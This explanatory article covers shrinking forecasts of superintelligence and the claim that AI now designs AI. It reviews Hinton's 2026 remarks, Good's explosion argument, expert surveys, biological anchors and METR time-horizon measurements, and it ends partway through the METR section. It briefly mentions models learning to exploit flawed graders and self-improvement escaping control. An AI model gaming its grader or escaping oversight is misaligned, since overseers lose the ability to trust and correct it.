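# Shrinking timelines to superintelligence and the claim that AI is now designing better AI

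## What the two claims say

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. No such system exists. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could build one and how soon, and their forecasts, called timelines, have shortened considerably in recent years. Over the same period, AI systems have taken on a growing share of the work of building new ones. Many researchers connect the two developments, reasoning that if AI can do AI research, progress should speed up and superintelligence should arrive sooner than past progress suggests.

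Geoffrey Hinton made both claims in Washington in September 2026. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Stan (2026) reported beforehand, in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, that Senator Sanders had invited Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to a private bipartisan briefing on 16 September. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* quotes from an account that NBC News published the day after the briefing. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said that predictions for superintelligence used to be 30 or 50 years, then came down to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now say only a few. He told reporters after the briefing that "AI has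 now reached the point where AI is designing better AI". He called this recursive self-improvement and said it would get out of control unless people slowed down.

The meeting was closed, so the public knows these remarks through press accounts, which differ. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost Greece, reports that Hinton gave the one-year warning as he was leaving, while NDTV Profit places it inside the briefing, but this difference hardly matters. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* makes a more serious error by putting "maybe a year" directly after the forecast, as if superintelligence itself were a year off. The same article also gives a year as the time left to put safeguards in place, so it appears to have joined two separate remarks. On the better-supported reading, one year is Hinton's deadline for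 legislators and "a few years" is his summary of what researchers expect.

### Why the second claim is a reason for the first

The claim that timelines are shrinking is about forecasters' opinions, and anyone can check it by comparing forecasts from different years. The claim that AI is designing better AI is about what happens inside laboratories. Either could be true without the other. Forecasters might have shortened their timelines because chatbots surprised them, not because of automated research, and AI might do a lot of work in laboratories without bringing superintelligence any closer.

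Hinton did not explain the connection in the remarks that NDTV Profit quotes, but he did in a paper released later that month with Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving AI. The idea goes back to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a simple version of the loop, in which version one of a model produces a faster and more capable version two, which produces version three, and the improvements grow at each turn. A forecaster who expects this loop to start soon has a reason to give less weight to the past pace of progress, because people set that pace.

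For AI's role in designing AI to imply shorter timelines to superintelligence, AI must help with the work that limits progress and speed up the whole process, including the parts where researchers wait for chips. For AI's contribution to keep accelerating progress, each gain must make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. The gains must also be broad, because a system could become superb at programming and mathematics while other cognitive work lagged behind. Even the Hindustan Times article, which treats the prospect as serious, says a self-improving AI is likely to face speed limits, at least at first.

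### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Three terms recur in the forecasts, and each sets a different standard. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and each forecast uses its own definition, so an AGI date means little without the definition behind it. High-level machine intelligence, the target in surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet that standard by a slim margin. Superintelligence requires a wide margin over the best humans, though only in cognitive work.

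These distinctions are easily lost. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports Hinton's remark about superintelligence as a remark about AGI, which turns a forecast of machines far more capable than humans into one of machines about as capable as humans. A bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and also any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. An AI could meet the second definition while being mediocre at most things. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* defines the term as systems more capable than any human and operating beyond human control, which makes the feared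 outcome part of the definition. Donald Trump, according to Common Dreams, has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever government documents used to say "artificial intelligence", which extends the term to AI that already exists.

A timeline is usually given as a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2100, and a 30% chance of never arriving. Her median is 2040, but she is not predicting that AGI will arrive that year. She thinks there is an even chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2040, and the single year she considers most likely may well be earlier. Her median is also not an average date, because "never" has no date to average.

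Surveys often take each respondent's median year and report the middle one, which doesn't show how far apart the respondents are. If they are split between about 2030 and about 2080, the reported year can be one that hardly any of them gave. It can also change between surveys because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

A forecast given as "years away" gets shorter as time passes, even if the predicted date stays the same. A forecaster who said 2040 in 2010 and still says 2040 in 2026 has gone from 30 years to 14 without revising anything. Hinton's forecasts are therefore easier to compare as dates. In KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), he said he had long thought an AI with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years off, but that it might now be only five, which would be 2028. His 2026 summary of what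 other researchers say puts it "only a few years" away, which, counted from September 2026, is about the same date or slightly later. Hinton did change his mind when he went from decades to years, but he had done so by 2023, and the 2026 summary fits the short end of what he said then.

### How a laboratory makes a new model

Judging the claim that AI is designing AI requires a rough idea of how a language model is made. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. To make one, people first gather text, code and images, discard what is low-quality, and increasingly have existing models generate more data. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely next time. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of specialised chips,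 for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and code, but it only continues text.

Reinforcement learning makes the model more useful. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a set of automated software tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. Engineers have to build the tasks and the graders, and if a grader is flawed, the model learns to exploit the flaws.

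The research itself takes place around these two stages. To avoid committing months of computing to an untested idea, researchers first try a change, such as a new network design or a different mix of data, on small models and keep it if the advantage holds as the models grow. They evaluate the results with benchmark exams, expert probing and safety tests, then use what they learn to plan the next experiments and decide whether to release the model.

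All of this uses compute, the laboratory's stock of computing power. Laboratories use training compute to build models and experiment compute to test ideas. An AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still need days on the chips, and better code does not produce more chips. Better algorithms can, however, reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

AI can take over some of the jobs involved in building AI more easily than others. Hindustan Times lists theorists, coders, engineers who scale toy models up to production size, people who look for new data, and safety teams. Human coders may soon do their job without writing any code, while negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers may stay with people for some time. Intuition has been a poor guide to which of these jobs are safe from automation. Designing new algorithms seemed one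 of the safer ones until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it.

### Four readings of "AI designs AI"

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that AI writes code that people use to build AI. The standard example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In this sense, Hinton's statement is true but not very new. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

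A stronger reading is that AI does research tasks under human direction. Business Standard describes a project in which Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it, working for over 800 cumulative hours. But humans chose the problem, and the agents spent far more time on it than the two researchers did. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development also fits this reading, though it sounds like a bigger claim. The Los Angeles Times explains that the company uses "leads" to mean Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

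This may not make progress faster, because a laboratory could produce far more code without getting better models sooner. But a finding from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that AI may be speeding up progress. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years. METR also found that the increased use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. The 80% refers only to the extra speed, so if the pace went from one unit to two, AI's increased role would account for 0.8 of the two units, or 40% of the new pace.

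The most ambitious reading is that AI designs and trains its successor without people. No one has shown this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for this case and says "We are not there yet". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance of a system capable of it by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Hindustan Times, though such a system would not necessarily be superintelligent. The closest published case is A-Evolve-Training, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) single out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* from a survey of 1,250 papers. Over several weeks, with no human in the loop, it ran all the post-training, the stage after pretraining, of a model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on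 a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the external score stood still, and it began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. The result is impressive, but the system started from an existing model, and people had fixed the objective and the range of changes it could try.

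Hinton's sentence blurs these readings. His present-tense claim that "AI is designing better AI" is true of code and supervised research tasks, but his warning that "it is going to get out of control" relies on the case where people are no longer involved. Calling both recursive self-improvement hides the step between them, and Hinton is not the only one to use the term loosely. The Los Angeles Times notes that some companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others reserve it for the fully autonomous process.

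### How much the word "self-improvement" covers

Chen and colleagues aimed to clarify this vocabulary. They sorted the papers they reviewed, all posted between 2024 and 2026, first by what the system improves.

| What the system improves | How it does so | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revises its drafts, adapts its weights to the query, or rewrites the prompts, tools and memory around it | 393 |
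| Its weights, in a training phase | Learns from data, rewards or opponents that it generates | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Strengthens the judges and tests that define "better" | 318 |
| The research process | Proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, discovers algorithms | 139 |
| None: theory, limits and safety | | 60 |

A model that rereads an answer and corrects a mistake falls in the top row. A system that invents a better training algorithm falls in the fourth, which holds 11% of the papers. That row also includes automated scientists for mathematics and physics, so the share about automating AI research is smaller still. Most of what researchers publish as self-improvement is therefore different from what Hinton was describing.

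The survey then sorts systems into three categories by who validates the improvement. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, the system gets its signal automatically, for example from a test suite, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed work falls into the second category. It is also what the survey calls bounded, meaning that the system improves against a fixed external standard. Open-ended self-improvement, where the system also rewrites the standard, is rare.

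They explain the pattern by arguing that an improvement loop is only as good as its evaluator. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program or a proof checker can catch errors, but degrades in areas without a comparable check. The survey cites an influential result by Huang and colleagues that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Choosing which research questions deserve attention is even harder to check automatically, and Chen and colleagues identify it as the main reason that humans remain in the loop.

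The counts should be read with some caution because the corpus is a sample that favours recent, busy topics, one person did the classification, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that publish only what they choose. The scheme is also limited for judging Hinton's claim, because neither axis records speed. A closed loop may run for weeks without making progress, and a laboratory whose staff check everything may still move twice as fast as it used to. Chen and colleagues say the most neglected niche in the field is measuring self-improvement to a standard that governments could rely on.

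## 1965 to 2023: forecasts measured in decades and the first large revisions

The idea that machines might design better machines is far older than any of the systems that Chen and colleagues reviewed. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that at this point an explosion "will clearly occur". People usually quote a later version, from his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), and date it 1965.

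### Good's argument and its missing premise

The argument takes up only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

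Good opens with a definition, which leaves open whether any machine will ever meet it. His premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity is hard to dispute, though building them also takes factories. His inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is nearly sound. If people designed the first one, something far better than people at design should be able to improve on their work. But Good compares the machine with any one person, and building a modern AI system takes a large organisation. A machine could surpass every individual designer and still fall short of a thousand of them working together with decades of published research.

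A machine's ability to design a better machine does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, though Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the next scores are 175 and 187.5. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. If the gains instead stay the same size but each takes twice as long as the last, ability has no ceiling, but progress becomes slower and slower. Good needed a further premise about how large each gain would be and how long it would take, and he did not supply one. Research often gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

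Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, wrote about the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether that return rises or falls as the process continues. He called this an open problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. An explosion then requires the effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Bostrom also separated the time it takes to reach human-level AI from the time it takes to go from there to superintelligence, and surveys have used this division ever since.

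### The record of early predictions

Good and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, both made forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 dated predictions like these. More than a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. The science fiction writer Charles Platt had noticed a similar pattern, now called Platt's law, that forecasts of strong AI always put it about thirty years away. According to Alexander's 2022 blog post *Bio Anchors*,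 Vernor Vinge gave 2023 as the date in a 1993 speech, though Vinge knew of the law and may have been joking.

The Maes–Garreau law is the claim that people expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. It is named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who noticed the habit among her colleagues, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim by comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths, as they would have if the claim were true.

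A forecast that always puts human-level AI 25 years away can still be correct. Someone who thinks it depends on a discovery with a 2.7% chance of being made in any given year should give a median of about 25 years, every year, until the discovery is made. But such a forecast doesn't show whether human-level AI is getting closer. Finding that out requires asking similar people the same question several times and seeing whether the date moves.

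### Who answers matters: surveys from 1972 to 2013

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the answers from his graph as 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures are probably head counts rather than percentages, because they add up to 62 and no number of people out of 67 rounds to 17%. Either way, most of those who answered expected it to take at least fifty years.

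The field was no more hopeful in 2006, at a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. Of 123 participants who voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. People already working on general AI were much more optimistic. At a 2009 AGI conference, 21 respondents estimated a 50% chance that a machine would do Nobel-level research by 2045.

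Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this high-level machine intelligence, a name that AI Impacts later gave to a much harder target. They also asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 2 years, and within 30. The medians for each group were:

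| Group | Responses | 50% chance of human-level machine | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

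Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses and heavily influenced the headline date of 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) makes this criticism and counts only the 29 most cited authors as leading experts. The groups disagree more about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect it in less than 30 years, but the most cited researchers in their sample gave that a 50% chance.

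Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since its early days, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to find out whether other sceptics had also stayed away. Three replied, far too few to tell.

Nobody in this survey gave a date for superintelligence directly, but the medians allow a rough estimate. A respondent who held exactly the overall medians would give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 75% chance within 30 years of that. If the time between the two doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, she must give superintelligence at least a 37.5% chance by 2070. The medians of the most cited authors imply at least a 25% chance by 2080. These estimates roughly match the longer end of the range Hinton recalled in 2026, when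 he said that forecasts for superintelligence used to be 30 or 50 years.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed a larger group with less reason to be interested in general AI. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2022. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to six venues and offered participants $50. This time 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which were the latest in the series until AI Impacts published another round in 2026.

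Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence, in the strict sense that covers every task, would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
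| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Intelligence explosion argument "broadly correct" | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

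Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, researchers' forecast date moved by only one year, rather than receding as Platt's law predicts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that gave 2060 for a slightly easier target, "almost every" task rather than every task. Some of the 2016 respondents also took part, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. From 2022, the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months.

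Forecasts probably moved earlier because of the systems released between the two surveys, which included ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Claude. This is an inference, since AI Impacts did not ask respondents why their dates differed from those of the year before. The wider sample is an unlikely explanation, because the 2023 survey drew on more venues but respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. Question wording is also an unlikely explanation. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the year for a given probability and the other half to name the probability for a given year. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, both sooner than the 37 years that the two methods together had produced in 2022.

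Oddly, little else moved. AI Impacts also asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks that had also appeared in the 2022 survey, the forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The forecast year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2029 to 2027.

The median date moved 13 years partly because forecasts were spread over many decades, so a moderate change in probability could move it a long way. In the 2022 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives about a 33% chance by 2047, compared with 50% in the 2023 survey. This rough estimate suggests that respondents did change their minds, but less dramatically than the 13-year shift implies.

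The date also fits an old pattern rather well. In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away.

### All tasks or all occupations

In a second version of the feasibility question, AI Impacts asked 774 of the 2023 respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for every task.

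The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Yet the dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents who got the occupations version first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing and mathematics, which resemble the respondents' own work, were the most common suggestion. Thinking through actual jobs may have made full automation harder to believe in. Some respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also account for some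 of the gap.

Rewording the question therefore changes the answer five times as much as the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. It would be a mistake to treat 2047 as the field's considered view when a different description of much the same event produces 2116. The comparison over time is more reliable because AI Impacts kept its wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

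Forecasts of smaller milestones should be easier to check, but someone still has to decide when a milestone has been reached. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the 2016 respondents' forecasts, concedes that this is "hard and subjective". Some of the respondents' errors came from expecting progress too soon. For example, the median respondent expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a human by 2022, and the article counts that milestone as missed.

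### What researchers made of the explosion argument

AI Impacts gave some respondents a version of Good's argument that specified a speed, which Good had not done. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will accelerate technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about a 50% chance that the argument was broadly correct.

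Researchers thus moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but even after ChatGPT they were no more inclined to share Good's assumption that superintelligence would quickly follow. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans" within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had found the same figure a decade earlier for an easier target.

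Their views on what drives progress may be part of the reason. AI Impacts asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. If researchers' effort matters that little, a supply of machine researchers should speed up progress less than Good supposed. But implausibly many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some probably misread the question.

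The researchers also did not expect machines to take over their own work soon. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune an open-source language model without help by 2028, but they expected it to take 12 years before AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper and 19 years, until about 2042, before it could research and write one.

### Biological anchors

Survey respondents give dates without showing how they reached them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, later one of the three experts Sanders invited to brief senators, published a forecast whose reasoning anyone could examine. She was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would then double every two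 and a half years instead of about every 25.

Her method, known as biological anchors, has four steps:

1. Guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra took her guesses from biology. The main ones assume a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain, and they differ in how long the tasks are from which it has to learn. Longer tasks make training more expensive, because the model must do more work before it finds out whether it succeeded. The most extreme guess is the computation that all animal brains performed over the whole of evolution.
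2. Give each guess a weight, which turns them into one probability distribution over the amount of computation required.
3. Project how much effective computation a developer could afford each year. This is the money available, multiplied by the computation a dollar buys, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the affordable amount would cover.

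The result, as Alexander (2022) gives it in *Biological Anchors*, was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A little mathematics shows which of these steps matter most. If a developer can afford an amount *C* today, a transformative model requires *R*, and effective computation grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}.$$

GPT-3, the largest model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which left a gap of around twelve powers of ten. At the growth Cotra expected, a factor of about 3.6 a year, closing that gap takes 22 years. (Her own dates were later because she assumed growth in spending would eventually slow.) If a guess about the brain is wrong by a factor of ten, the result changes by less than two years. But if the growth factor *g* is 10.7 instead of 3.6, the result falls from 22 years to 12.

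Actual growth was about 10.7. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports John Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs with figures for 2020 to 2025 from the research institute Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch estimates 200%, a tripling. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because it would be a broader target than a single benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

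Crox made the correction in Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got AGI in 2030. Alexander finds this impressive because most of the structure held up and one bad input caused most of the error. But the inputs were corrected in hindsight, so a match with current opinion isn't a successful prediction, and 2030 has not come. Cotra's target was also much more demanding than most definitions of AGI. AGI could arrive well before 2050 without the economy doubling every two and a half years, in which case her original median might still be about right.

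Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. That ten-year shift is a rough measure of how much the possibility changed a forecast in 2023.

Cotra had already reached a similar conclusion less formally. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15%, her estimate two years earlier, to 35%, and gave a 15% chance by 2030. She published the update in August 2022, before ChatGPT, at about the time AI Impacts' respondents were still answering 2060.

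The first change she listed was a lower bar for what AI would need to do. She had been picturing a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems would quickly produce the rest. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made its work ten times faster would cut that to one year. Programming also looked easier for a model to learn than science in general, since there is a great deal of code to learn from and a program can be tested in seconds. Smaller changes also shortened her timeline. For example, deep learning had kept improving with scale, and she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

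This is the 1959 version of Good's argument, in which the machine only has to be good enough at designing machines, and here it was the main reason for a shorter timeline. It has the same weakness, which readers immediately raised. They objected that AI research is limited by computing power as well as by people, even in many small experiments, so researchers who work ten times faster will not make the field move ten times faster. Cotra warned that most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and that she constantly heard that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She also suspected that she was reluctant to move far from her published numbers, which would bias her toward longer timelines.

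### Hinton changes his mind

In the spring of 2023, Hinton revised his forecast from 30–50 years to perhaps five. That May, he posted a range of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, "without much confidence". The five years that the press tended to repeat was the low end of that range, which runs from 2028 to 2043.

In interviews around the time he left Google, including one with MIT Technology Review, Geoffrey Hinton explained why he had shortened his forecast. For decades he had assumed that AI would improve as researchers made it more like the brain, but two things persuaded him that digital systems might already have the better design. First, GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any person, even though the largest language models had perhaps one trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He took this as a sign that the models' training algorithm might be better at learning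 than the brain is. Second, a thousand copies of a model can each train on different material and then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their weights, whereas people can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing.

The point about copying is solid, and laboratories train models in much this way. The comparison of connections is weaker. A language model knows more than a person partly because it has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that. Packing knowledge into few connections is different from learning quickly. Both reasons bear on whether digital intelligence can overtake human intelligence, but neither yields a date, so it's hard to see how they would lead anyone to choose five years over twenty. Neither depends on AI doing AI research, and his 2026 claim to reporters that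 AI is designing better AI was not among the reasons he gave in 2023 for cutting his own timeline from decades to years.

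## 2024 to spring 2026: task-length trends, AI 2027 and forecasts that moved both ways

In March 2025, METR estimated the length of tasks that AI systems could complete and found that it was doubling at a fairly steady rate. Forecasters could extrapolate this trend to estimate when AI would complete tasks of whatever length they thought would matter. Much of the disagreement about timelines since then has been about whether to trust that extrapolation.

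### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 automatically scored tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours.

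The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where nobody tried or nobody succeeded, researchers estimate the length.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
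3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes people a time *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other fitted number, *β*, sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

4. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

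A model's time horizon, which people often misread, measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work by itself, as one of the paper's main authors stresses in a clarification published by METR (2026). A model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

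METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. On tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an insider only 7 to 24 minutes, and an automated AI researcher would have to replace insiders.

### The series and its competing growth rates

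GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The later figures come from a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
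| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 6 to 98 h, before the March correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The rows up to Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The Mythos figure, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also gives, is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

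Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months. The rate depends heavily on where the line starts and on which tasks METR uses:

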